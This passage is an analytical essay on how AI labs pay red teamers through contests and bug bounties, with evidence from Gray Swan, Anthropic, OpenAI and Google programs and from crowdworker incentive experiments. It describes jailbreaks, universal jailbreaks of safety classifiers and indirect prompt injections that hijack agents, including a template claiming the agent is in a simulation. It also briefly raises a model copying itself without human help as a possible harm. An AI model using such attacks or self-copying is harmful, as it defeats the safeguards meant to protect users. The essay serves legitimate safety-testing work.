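Counting breaks also rewards people for reusing a trick. The spring 2025 rules gave no extra credit for breaking the same model twice on the same behavior, but a participant could use one template on many models and behaviors. In the later contest, one person made 63 submissions, covering 21 scenarios and nine models, with a template claiming that the agent was inside a simulation. That breadth is useful evidence of a general weakness, but the lab doesn't need dozens of near-copies to learn about it.

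A test of automated attackers suggests that duplicate attacks have little value for training as well. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers trained two versions of a small model, each to resist the attacks found by a different tool. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers tested both versions on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. Against attacks it had never seen, the version trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups, and the researchers attributed it partly to tools rewording the same few tricks. They built a tool that gets an extra reward for using a new technique. A contest could do the same by giving more points for new methods than for repeated ones, though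 judges would have to decide what counts as new.

Gray Swan has since made the indirect-injection contest a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, IPI Black, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also runs private contests for labs, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

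### Unpaid losers, secret methods and sabotage

Most people who enter a contest earn little. In both 2025 contests, the prize pool came to about $86 per entrant. Entrants in the spring contest averaged about 900 attempts each, so if an attempt took one minute, the average pay was less than $6 an hour, compared with the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its red teamers on Upwork. The typical spring entrant probably earned less than the average, since half the prize money depended on rank. Gray Swan also carried winnings under $100 over to later contests, so someone who won the average amount got no cash at the time.

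Supporters can reply that people enter by choice and gain more than money. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly practice contest, gives participants a public record that can help them get paid security work, and the top ten in spring 2025 could skip straight to job interviews. These rewards also go mostly to people who do well, and people who expect to lose may stop entering. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red team the leading models, because the work has become more technical. About 15,000 people had joined the arena's online community, and Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. A lab that needs a particular expert could pay them by the hour and offer a prize on top.

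Ranking also discourages people from sharing what they learn, because a red teamer who explains a good method helps rivals overtake them. The rules of the spring 2025 contest also banned participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended. In the indirect-injection contest, four of the five most widely effective families of attack each came from a single person. That could be because people kept their best methods to themselves or because the methods were hard to find.

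Keeping a method out of the contest altogether is worse for the lab. Someone who finds a powerful attack during a $40,000 contest might save it for a $300,000 one, particularly if the labs are likely to fix the weakness once they see it. Waiting is risky, because another person may find the same attack or a new model may resist it. Gray Swan gives people a reason to submit early by paying bonuses for being first and breaking ties by speed. Frequent contests with similar prizes would also reduce the gain from waiting.

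Finally, people can improve their rank by making others do worse. This is difficult in most red-team contests, because participants attack the model separately and can't interfere with one another's attempts, though they could still leak a rival's method or make false complaints to the judges. Labelers can do it more directly if the lab ranks them by peer-prediction scores, because a labeler who misreports can lower the scores of the people the lab compares them with. In a small group, this might move them up the ranking. Zhang and Schoenebeck assume that misreporting changes a labeler's own score more than anyone else's, which is reasonable when each person has many peers. A lab with only a few labelers can avoid the problem by ranking them on gold questions, where one person's answers don't affect another's score.

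## The case for paying per finding: bounties

A bounty pays for each valid new finding and nothing for a search that fails. Software companies have long bought reports of security flaws this way. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* dates the company's program to 2010 and reports over $17 million in rewards to more than 700 people in 2025. Bounties suit a lab that can recognize a dangerous finding but can't predict who will make it. They are harder to run for AI models than for ordinary software, because a model's behavior varies between tries and the lab often has no simple fix.

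### From report to payment

Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example posts a bounty for getting its chatbot to change a prescribed dose. It first publishes the scope (which product to test and which outputs count) and what it pays at each level of severity. A hunter, the usual name for a red teamer who works for bounties, finds an attack and privately submits the input, the output and the steps for repeating it. A validator then triages the reports, discarding any that are incomplete or out of scope and rerunning the attacks in the rest. The next step is a duplicate check, because only the first person to report a weakness gets paid. If the finding is new, the validator rates its severity and the pharmacy pays the listed amount.

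HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for others, recommends in its guide *AI Bug Bounty* paying at least $200 for a low-severity finding, $750 for medium, $2,000 for high and $5,000 for critical. For a system that has already been tested extensively, the recommended range is higher, from $500 to $10,000. HackerOne also advises companies to freeze non-urgent updates while a bounty runs, so that the system doesn't change while hunters are testing it.

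Every report takes staff time, even if it earns no bounty. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes a freeze on one Google program amid a flood of poorly researched AI-written reports.

### When a search is worth the hunter's time

Suppose a search costs a hunter $2,000 worth of time and has a 20% chance of producing a valid finding. If it does, there is a 50% chance that nobody else has reported the same thing first. The reward that covers the cost on average is

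$2,000 / (0.2 × 0.5) = $20,000

Nine out of ten such searches earn nothing, so a hunter who needs a steady income would want more than $20,000.

Crowding raises the break-even reward. If n hunters search independently, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that a given hunter finds the weakness and reports it first is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / n

With eight hunters, this is about 10.4%, and a $20,000 reward is barely worth pursuing. With 20 hunters, it is 4.9%, and the reward would have to be about $40,500 to be worth pursuing.

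Hunters also give up sooner when they expect rivals. Suppose a hunter can stop at any time, each week of searching costs $500, and the hunter tries the best ideas first. The first week adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a finding, and the next three add 6, 4 and 2. With a $20,000 reward and no rivals, the hunter searches for three weeks, because the third week is worth $800 (0.04 × $20,000) and the fourth only $400. If rivals reduce the chance of being first to 50%, the third week is worth $400, so the hunter stops after two. At 30%, even the first week is worth just $480, so the hunter doesn't start. Like a crowded contest, a crowded bounty may attract many short searches and few long ones.

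*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race of this kind for software. Hunters and malicious attackers choose how hard to work, and only the first to find a severe flaw gains from it. A higher bounty makes hunters work harder and beat the attackers more often, but it also costs the company more. When the company can choose whom to invite, the best number of hunters is smaller than the number of attackers it expects, but grows with that number. The paper compares this with limiting entry to a contest. In the model, recognition is also part of a hunter's reward, so a program that brings prestige can pay less.

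### What a bounty can do that a wage can't

Paying only for results doesn't necessarily save money. In the example with eight hunters, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, so the lab expects to pay about $16,600 for searches that cost the hunters $16,000 in total. Hiring all eight at cost would be slightly cheaper, but the lab would have to know whom to hire and would pay them even if they did nothing.

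A bounty helps a lab select people because hunters know things about their own chances of success that the lab doesn't. If a search costs $4,000, someone with a promising idea and a 40% chance of success needs a $10,000 reward to break even, while someone with a 5% chance needs $80,000. A $20,000 bounty gives only the first person a financial reason to search, whereas an hourly wage attracts both.

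Bounties also reach people who have other jobs or would never pass a conventional screening. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report by the research organization Rethink Priorities, estimates that software bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money, and notes that the 22 most successful hunters on HackerOne had each earned over $1 million. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that one of the largest benefits of bounties is avoiding the bad incentives of other arrangements, such as having employees test their own company's product.

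A lab can also use a bounty to gauge how hard its model is to break. If capable people know about a $20,000 reward and nobody claims it, they may have decided that the likely payout wasn't worth the effort of searching. The lab can raise the reward until someone succeeds. But an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that the model is hard to break if nobody tried, so the lab also needs to know how many people searched and for how long.

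### Anthropic's universal-jailbreak bounties

Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* announced an invite-only program offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a prototype set of filters. A universal jailbreak is one technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants had to get detailed answers to all ten questions on a list. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid some red teamers in 2022, that time would have cost at least $60,000. The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so the result couldn't show that a usable product would be as hard to break.

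In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

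Anthropic had to use judgment to decide who had won. It accepted one of the four jailbreaks as universal. It called another borderline, because the entrant had supplied parts of one answer and had to change the attack substantially for some questions. The other two didn't meet the criteria. Anthropic still paid all four entrants a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised. That comes to about $15 per hour of searching, although the other entrants got nothing.

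An automated grader, a Claude model, decided whether each answer was detailed enough. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results. The grader also made the challenge easier than a real attack, because entrants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to repeated attacks.

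In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The program was invite-only so that Anthropic could give hunters timely feedback, and they had to apply or have taken part before. By 2026, the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hunters had to sign a confidentiality agreement and get the model to answer a fixed set of harmful biology questions.

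### OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

OpenAI's biology bounties have a similar design. The *Bio bug bounty* covered ChatGPT agent and invited applications from people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. It offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt to get answers to all ten questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* kept both amounts and required that the winning prompt not trigger the moderation system. The extra $15,000 for a universal prompt gives hunters a reason to look for a general weakness instead of a separate trick for each question.

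OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal prompt that worked on five questions, with smaller discretionary awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Participants apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

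OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 as well, only three months after setting the original amount, so the higher reward may not mean that the models had become harder to break. OpenAI may have wanted to attract better hunters or more of their time. It didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate safety bounty that is open to the public. It covers three main areas: harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. An indirect prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. SecurityWeek reported a maximum reward of $7,500.

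OpenAI paid for two findings in the first few days of its bounty program, at an average of $500, according to the technology news site DIGIT. According to a later Effective Altruism Forum post, it had paid for six, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250.

OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional findings, plus bonuses for clear reports and for hunters who keep contributing. OpenAI also applied the new amounts to reports still awaiting a reward, and topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. Like frequent contests, these changes give hunters less reason to save a finding for a larger reward.

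### Google's AI reward program

Google launched a separate bounty program for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. The limit is $15,000 for similar attacks on less central products, such as AI Studio, and for extracting sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, which probably includes bonuses. A single panel decides what each report earns. Jailbreaks and other attacks that only make a model produce unwanted content earn nothing.

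Google has disclosed more results than OpenAI. In 2024 it received about 150 reports of AI bugs and paid $55,000, according to the trade publication MediaPost. One report in six led to an important improvement, or about $2,200 per improvement. At an invite-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, bug hunters filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, roughly $5,700 per report, compared with less than $400 the year before. The invited experts may have found more serious flaws, but Google may also have paid more for the same kind of flaw. By October, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related findings, and most of that seems to have gone to hunters at the Tokyo event.

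### Why a jailbreak is harder to price than a software bug

A software bug can usually be reproduced reliably, but the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If a validator runs an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of failing the check, while one with a 70% success rate has about a 5% chance. Hunters therefore have to refine an attack until it works well over half the time before they can count on being paid.

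The threshold can also exclude dangerous attacks. If a malicious instruction on a web page takes over an agent one time in five, it would compromise about 200 of every 1,000 agents that read it. The forum post argues for a much lower threshold, or even a single success, because someone seeking help with a weapon needs the attack to work only once. OpenAI does accept unreliable attacks if their effect is serious enough and the hunter can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

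Many prompts can also exploit the same weakness, so a validator has to decide which ones count as new. HackerOne recommends specifying harmful outputs, called flags, in advance and paying a fixed amount for reaching one. For example, a prompt that produces an image containing blood might earn $250. Flags make success easier to judge, but a company still has to decide whether a second route to the same flag deserves another payment. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the problem by paying their top rewards for techniques that work on every question.

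It is often unclear what a lab should do with a valid finding. A software company can usually fix a bug by repairing the code. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that the potential for abuse often comes with a useful feature, so the company has to limit misuse without removing the feature. If a lab blocks one wording of a jailbreak, another may still work. This weakens the main benefit in Gal-Or and colleagues' model, where it matters whether a hunter or an attacker finds a flaw first. An attacker can still profit from a jailbreak that a hunter has reported if the lab hasn't stopped it. Separate filters make jailbreaks more like software bugs to fix, because Anthropic can quickly retrain its filters to cover new attacks. Even so, Anthropic treats its bounty as one of several safeguards, along with those filters and checks on users who get less restricted access.

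Slow fixes also delay publication, because a software company typically asks hunters to keep a flaw secret until it has released a repair. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that secrecy protects users from copycat attacks but also leaves them unaware of the danger, and both effects last longer when the repair is slow. If a jailbreak has no complete fix, there may be no clear point at which hunters can publish. Rethink Priorities worries that bounties could therefore hide striking examples of AI risk from the public, since hunters who might have published their findings would instead sell them to the lab and keep quiet.

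### Narrow scope and unexplained decisions

The forum post's main complaint is that the public programs exclude most jailbreaks, even those that produce dangerous information. The labs' reasons mostly concern what they can fix. OpenAI's rules describe such content problems as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google doesn't consider a bounty the right way to handle them and instead encourages people to report them through its products, where the report can include the model and context.

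These reasons are convincing for rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. Paying for each example of these would bring in a huge number of reports that are expensive to check and of little use. In 2022, OpenAI offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits for feedback on ChatGPT and received 1,500 entries. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, and suggested asking for a set of examples that reveal a single underlying problem.

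The labs' reasons are weaker for dangerous information. Their private bounties show that a lab can define success with a fixed list of questions and learn from the results even if it can't fully fix the problem. A public bounty would still require the lab to check many more reports, and the lab might not want to publish its questions. But it could open a short public challenge, as Anthropic did, and cap the total reward.

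Hunters also have to trust the lab to accept valid findings. A hunter must reveal an attack before the lab decides whether to pay, so the lab gets the information even if it rejects the finding. If the hunter in the first example expects the lab to reject half of all valid findings, the break-even reward rises from $20,000 to $40,000. A lab that earns hunters' trust by explaining its decisions can therefore attract the same effort with a smaller reward.

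OpenAI's six safety rewards are hard to interpret for this reason. According to the forum post, the most likely explanation is that the products were already fairly robust, but it is also possible that too few people knew about the program or that OpenAI was trying to pay as little as possible. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it has accepted and rejected. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article in Greek from December 5, reports a similar complaint from a researcher who says that Anthropic didn't answer emails about jailbreaks and that one still works. This is one person's account, and the lack of reply could be due to a backlog or a duplicate report rather than indifference.

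Labs could publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out details that would help attackers. They could also let an outsider judge the reports, who would have less reason to reject findings that embarrass the lab. In Rethink Priorities' preferred design, an independent organization or a government would define dangerous capabilities in advance and pay people who demonstrate them, with rewards of up to $1 million.

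### Bounties could produce the harm they look for

A bounty pays people to make a model do something dangerous, and some of them will succeed. Rethink Priorities compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Its examples of possible harm include a working phishing scam and a model that learns to copy itself without human help. Hunters with special access could also leak information about how the lab trained the model.

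In 2023, Rethink Priorities thought trial programs were unlikely to cause a catastrophe and worth running, partly because organizers could stop them as soon as problems appeared. It was less sure about permanent programs as models became more capable. It recommended reviewing the risks every year and ending bounties if they became too dangerous. Models have become far more capable since then, and OpenAI's biology bounty is now permanent.

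The usual reply is that malicious people will search for the same weaknesses anyway, without telling the lab. This is a good argument when attackers already have access to the model and the lab can act on what hunters find. It is weaker for a model that the lab hasn't released, because only the invited hunters can attack it. However, finding a weakness before release can prevent more harm later.

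Paying only the first person to report an attack also creates a risk that a hunter who comes second, with a working attack and no reward, might sell it or post it online. Confidentiality agreements and background checks make this less likely, but they keep out some of the unknown talent that a bounty is supposed to attract. A smaller payment for independent duplicates would give these hunters a reason to report their attacks, though it would also reward people who copy a friend's attack.

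## Does more money buy better work?

The evidence suggests that paying more improves the work when people can do better by trying harder and believe that their pay depends on how well they do. Supporters of flat pay argue that extra money leads people to take on more tasks but do each one much as before. Supporters of bonuses or bounties argue that it improves quality, as long as the lab ties it to good work.

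### Early experiments on Mechanical Turk

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from a 2009 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research. They paid people online to put traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart in chronological order. As the pay rose from one cent to ten cents per task, people did more tasks but were no more accurate. Those who earned more also thought the work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

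It's unclear whether any of the pay depended on accuracy. The Penn Gazette, reporting on a talk by Watts, mentions a bonus for accurate work. But *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) says that workers got a fixed sum for each completed task. If so, the result is unsurprising, because a fixed sum per task rewards speed. The result would then show the effect of a vendor raising a piece rate, but not the effect of a bonus for quality.

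Yin, Chen and Sun tested whether larger bonuses for good work improve its quality. Workers did two tasks in a row, each with a base payment of one cent and a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. In one experiment, they earned the bonus by clicking a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and in the other by spotting all five differences between two pictures. When both tasks had the same bonus, the size of the bonus made no significant difference to quality or effort.

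Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse on the second task than workers who stayed at 32, by about 64 clicks or 0.76 differences. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 did better on it than those who stayed at 4, by about 49 clicks or 0.3 differences. Workers seem to have judged the second bonus against the first. The researchers dropped everyone who misremembered whether the bonus had changed, so the effect on a typical group would probably be smaller.

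If labelers react the same way, a vendor that cuts a project's rate may get worse work than if it had paid the lower rate from the start. Mercor took this risk when it cut the rate on its Meta project, although labelers may react differently to an hourly wage than to a bonus of a few cents.

### When trying harder helps

By 2015, studies had found conflicting results on whether bonuses for quality worked. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) used a series of randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk to find out why the results differed.

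In the first, 1,000 workers looked for spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had inserted 20 mistakes so they could measure quality exactly, but didn't tell the workers. The researchers offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers could earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some got the bonus whatever they did, and the rest got no bonus.

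Paying every worker an extra dollar and offering a conditional bonus each led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. The bonus was cheaper because only about half of the workers earned it. It cost 47 cents per worker, or about 36 cents per additional mistake found, compared with 77 cents per additional mistake when everyone got the dollar.

The improvement from the unconditional dollar seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues explain it by pointing out that Mechanical Turk lets a customer reject bad work and pay nothing, so workers may treat even a fixed payment as conditional. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximizes

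p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about how likely work of quality q is to earn each payment. Suppose a second reading of the article would take 10 cents' worth of effort and, in the worker's opinion, raise the chance of acceptance by 8 percentage points. At a payment of 50 cents, the second reading is worth only 4 cents, so the worker skips it. At $1.50 it is worth 12 cents, so the worker does it.

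The experiment supports this explanation. Some workers in each group learned that they would get the base payment if they found just one mistake, and the first mistake appeared within the first three lines. Workers with no bonus found about 1.5 fewer mistakes when they had this guarantee. A higher hourly wage may therefore improve labels only if labelers think they could lose the job for careless work. A vendor that raises pay but never checks the work would lose most of this benefit.

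Ho and colleagues then varied the size of the bonus and the standard for earning it. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, while 50 cents and $1 both improved the work. These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. One study that found no benefit had offered a bonus of 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of the bonus didn't matter, but all their bonuses were at least four times the base payment, and they had no group without a bonus. Their smallest bonus may already have drawn out as much effort as workers were willing to give.

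The exact standard mattered less, although requiring workers to find every mistake that others had found gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up. A vague standard worked better than a precise one. Workers who had to find 25% as many mistakes as others caught 1.9 more than workers who had to find five, even though 25% of the 20 mistakes is also five. Workers with the vague target didn't know how many mistakes there were, and may have kept looking to be safe. A lab that publishes an easy target risks getting work that only just meets it.

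Bonuses also improved a second task, in which workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical. They did nothing clear for two others:

- In copying out handwriting, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement.
- In transcribing short clips of heavily accented speech, workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but none of three bonus schemes helped. Many workers probably couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

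Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort leads to better work. As a rough test, they compared how long workers took with how well they did. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more pairs of pictures judged correctly, but time wasn't significantly related to quality in handwriting or transcription. Slower workers may also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't proof. But a customer can run it cheaply on a small group before paying any bonuses. It seems worth doing, because *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2016) reports that the researchers often guessed wrong about which tasks would respond to effort.

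### From spelling mistakes to preference labels

None of these experiments asked people to compare answers from a language model. The closest one that Ho and colleagues review is in an early workshop paper by Christopher Harris, in which workers judged the relevance of resumes. Bonuses increased their accuracy and the time they spent. The more recent trial of gold questions on Prolific can't show whether bonuses improve preference labels, because everyone in it could earn one.

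Some labeling work resembles the tasks that Ho and colleagues tested. A bonus should help when labelers check a long answer for invented facts, because this is much like proofreading, where a careful reader finds more errors. Comparing two answers when one is obviously better is more like the handwriting task, where nearly everyone was right anyway. A generalist judging a proof in organic chemistry is like someone straining to understand an unfamiliar accent, so the lab should hire a chemist instead.

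Close calls are harder to classify. The time test needs a measure of quality, such as agreement with an expert, but on close calls even a careful labeler agrees with an expert barely more often than chance. Time spent would then appear almost unrelated to quality, even if careful reading gave the lab exactly the information it wanted. The lab could run the test on clearer pairs instead, but it would have to assume that labelers behave similarly on both.

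Pay is also not the only thing that affects how carefully people work. Vaughan describes an experiment in which workers labeled medical images. Those told that the labels would help cancer researchers labeled more images than those told nothing, but no more accurately. Those told that their labels would be thrown away did worse work. Labelers who don't know who the customer is or what happens to their labels may feel somewhat like this last group, and making up for that with a bonus would be expensive.

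### Google triples its top reward

The experiments with crowdworkers involved payments of cents for minutes of work. The best evidence on bounties comes from July 2024, when Google raised the maximum reward in its main bug bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards there had hardly changed since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

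Their data covers 957 security bugs from 487 hunters, excluding duplicates and anything that came from grants or special events. They compared these with 367 bugs from 199 hunters in two Google programs whose posted rewards had stayed about the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. If something other than pay had made hunters more active across Google, activity should have risen in those two programs too.

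In the program with higher rewards, the number of bugs rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, compared with 11% in the comparison programs. But the total varied a lot from month to month, and it might have been rising anyway. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at July. The gap was about 10 bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28, so the higher rewards may have had no effect on the total.

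The total is also harder to interpret because Google moved bugs in its cloud products into a separate program in October 2024. These had been about 40% of the original program, and the new one had similar rewards and its own publicity. Wang and colleagues included both programs in their main results. When they left out cloud bugs, the overall rise disappeared.

The evidence is better for the most valuable bugs. Google assigns each bug a tier based on the importance of the affected product and a severity based on what the attack could do. Reviewers can also mark reports of exceptional quality as high merit. Top-tier bugs rose by three a month, and the 2.3-a-month gap between the two trend lines was statistically significant. High-merit reports roughly tripled. Both increases remained when the researchers left out cloud bugs, and neither appeared in the comparison programs.

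Wang and colleagues summarize the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. The number of high-merit reports rose 211% while their average reward rose 157%, so their elasticity is 1.34.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
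| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 → 3.3 | not given | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The large top-tier figure is based on very few bugs. The shares that Wang and colleagues report imply about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. Two or three more or fewer bugs before the increase would have changed the percentage greatly, which is why the interval is so wide. It is reasonable to conclude that higher pay brought in many more top-tier bugs, but not that a lab would get 7% more of them for each 1% it adds to the reward.

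The lower figures may understate how hunters responded. The average reward rises when Google pays more for the same bug or when hunters find better bugs. In the comparison programs, the average reward rose 76% even though the posted amounts stayed about the same. Part of the increase in the main program must also reflect better bugs, so dividing by the full increase makes the elasticity smaller.

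Even when higher rewards draw a strong response, each additional report is expensive, because the company also pays more for bugs it would have received anyway. Google's monthly spending on high-merit reports rose by about $53,000, and it received 3.2 more of them a month. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional report cost about $16,800, while the average reward was $13,000. For all bugs, the same calculation gives about $11,500 for each additional bug, nearly three times the average reward. Google limited this cost by raising rewards the most for the best bugs and leaving its lowest tier unchanged.

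### A few productive newcomers

Hunters who had taken part before the increase shifted toward valuable targets, contributing a larger share of top-tier and high-merit bugs than in earlier periods. Bugs in the program's middle tier, which covers ordinary Google products, fell by half as a share of all bugs. Some of the gain in valuable bugs therefore probably came from people who would otherwise have reported less important ones. Google may not mind this, since its staff have to process the less important reports too.

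The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same after the increase, but some of the later ones each found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers typically had. No single person accounted for the difference, and none of the most productive had come from another Google program.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two types of bug hunter. Incidental hunters come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up. They make up most of the participants, and tripling the reward doesn't make them come across more bugs. Professionals search for a living, so they compare rewards and go where the pay is best. On this account, the few people a higher reward attracts are the ones who find the most.

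The new professionals may have been better than earlier newcomers, or may have worked harder because the reward was higher. Some may also have left other companies' programs. Google gains either way, but users of other companies' software lose if researchers find bugs in Google's software instead of theirs. AI labs would face the same problem if they outbid one another for a small number of skilled red teamers.

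The researchers also followed the counts through September 2025. The total kept growing and more newcomers arrived, but top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in the year, possibly because hunters had already found the easier of the valuable bugs in late 2024. A large pay increase may therefore produce a burst of findings as hunters work through a backlog, and a lab that budgets from the first six months could expect too many findings later.

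But in 2025, hunters also began using AI tools widely, other companies raised their rewards, and Google added AI products to one of the comparison programs. Wang and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on 2024 and say it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from the higher rewards.

### Pay and original ideas

Red teaming is partly creative, since the most useful attacks are often ones that nobody has thought of. High-merit reports are the closest thing to a measure of originality in the Google data, because reviewers often give that label to novel work. These reports increased, which suggests that higher pay can encourage originality, or at least doesn't prevent it. However, hunters may also have earned the label by documenting ordinary bugs more thoroughly.

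Experiments on problem-solving have found similar results, with some exceptions. Ho and colleagues cite a review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth of 74 laboratory papers, which found that performance pay tends to improve results on tasks where more effort helps, including problem-solving. They also describe an experiment in which students answered 50 IQ test questions. Students scored higher when the bonus for right answers was large enough, but a very small bonus led to lower scores than no bonus. Psychologists have suggested that a token payment weakens the enjoyment or pride that would otherwise motivate people, though not everyone accepts this explanation.

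If red teamers react like those students, a lab with little money to spend might do better to offer public credit than a token bounty. OpenAI's safety bounty, with an average recent payout of $250, could be small enough to cause the same reaction in someone who had spent days on an attack.

Very large rewards can also make performance worse. Yin, Chen and Sun cite experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which people did worse when the stakes were very high, probably because the pressure made them overreact. The tasks relied mostly on intuition and simple skills. The danger seems greater in a short live contest than in a standing bounty, because a bounty hunter who has weeks to search and can try again after each failure is under less pressure.

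### From software bugs to jailbreaks

The finding about newcomers probably carries over to AI models, because skill at attacking them is just as unequal. A reward that attracts five people like the few who produced most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 project could be far more useful than one that attracts 500 beginners. But labs reserve their largest jailbreak rewards for invited or approved hunters. If the application process puts off talented outsiders, a higher reward will mostly redirect the efforts of people the lab already knows.

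Hunters also seem likely to choose what to work on based on a lab's price list, as they did with Google's. So the lab needs to choose its categories carefully, because people will spend less time on whatever it pays less for.

Higher rewards may bring in more low-value findings in red teaming than in bug bounties. Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters were already finding nearly all the easy bugs they could, so paying more brought in few extra ones. Red teamers can keep rewording an easy jailbreak that works, so a higher reward for every successful prompt could bring in many more near-copies.

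At the other extreme, a model can be so hard to break that more effort rarely produces anything, as bounty hunters found with Anthropic's first set of filters. If none of the people looking can find a weakness, a higher reward can help only by attracting someone with different skills or paying for a much longer search. Similarly, in the transcription task, a bonus couldn't help people hear words they didn't recognize.

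AI tools are the largest reason for caution, because the 2024 figures measure how much human effort a higher reward attracted before hunters could hand much of the searching and writing to a machine. When a report takes minutes to produce, even a modest reward can attract a huge number of bad reports, as Google's open-source program found in 2026. The same tools may also help skilled hunters find serious weaknesses faster, so each dollar of reward would buy more. Wang and colleagues leave both effects as open questions.

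Labs could answer some of these questions with data they already have. OpenAI doubled its biology bounty for GPT-5.5 in July 2026 without changing the model, which removes one of the main difficulties in comparing the periods before and after. If it published how many people searched in each period, how many hours they spent, and how many valid findings they made, outsiders could estimate how much difference the extra $25,000 made.

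## Do people report honestly when honesty pays best?

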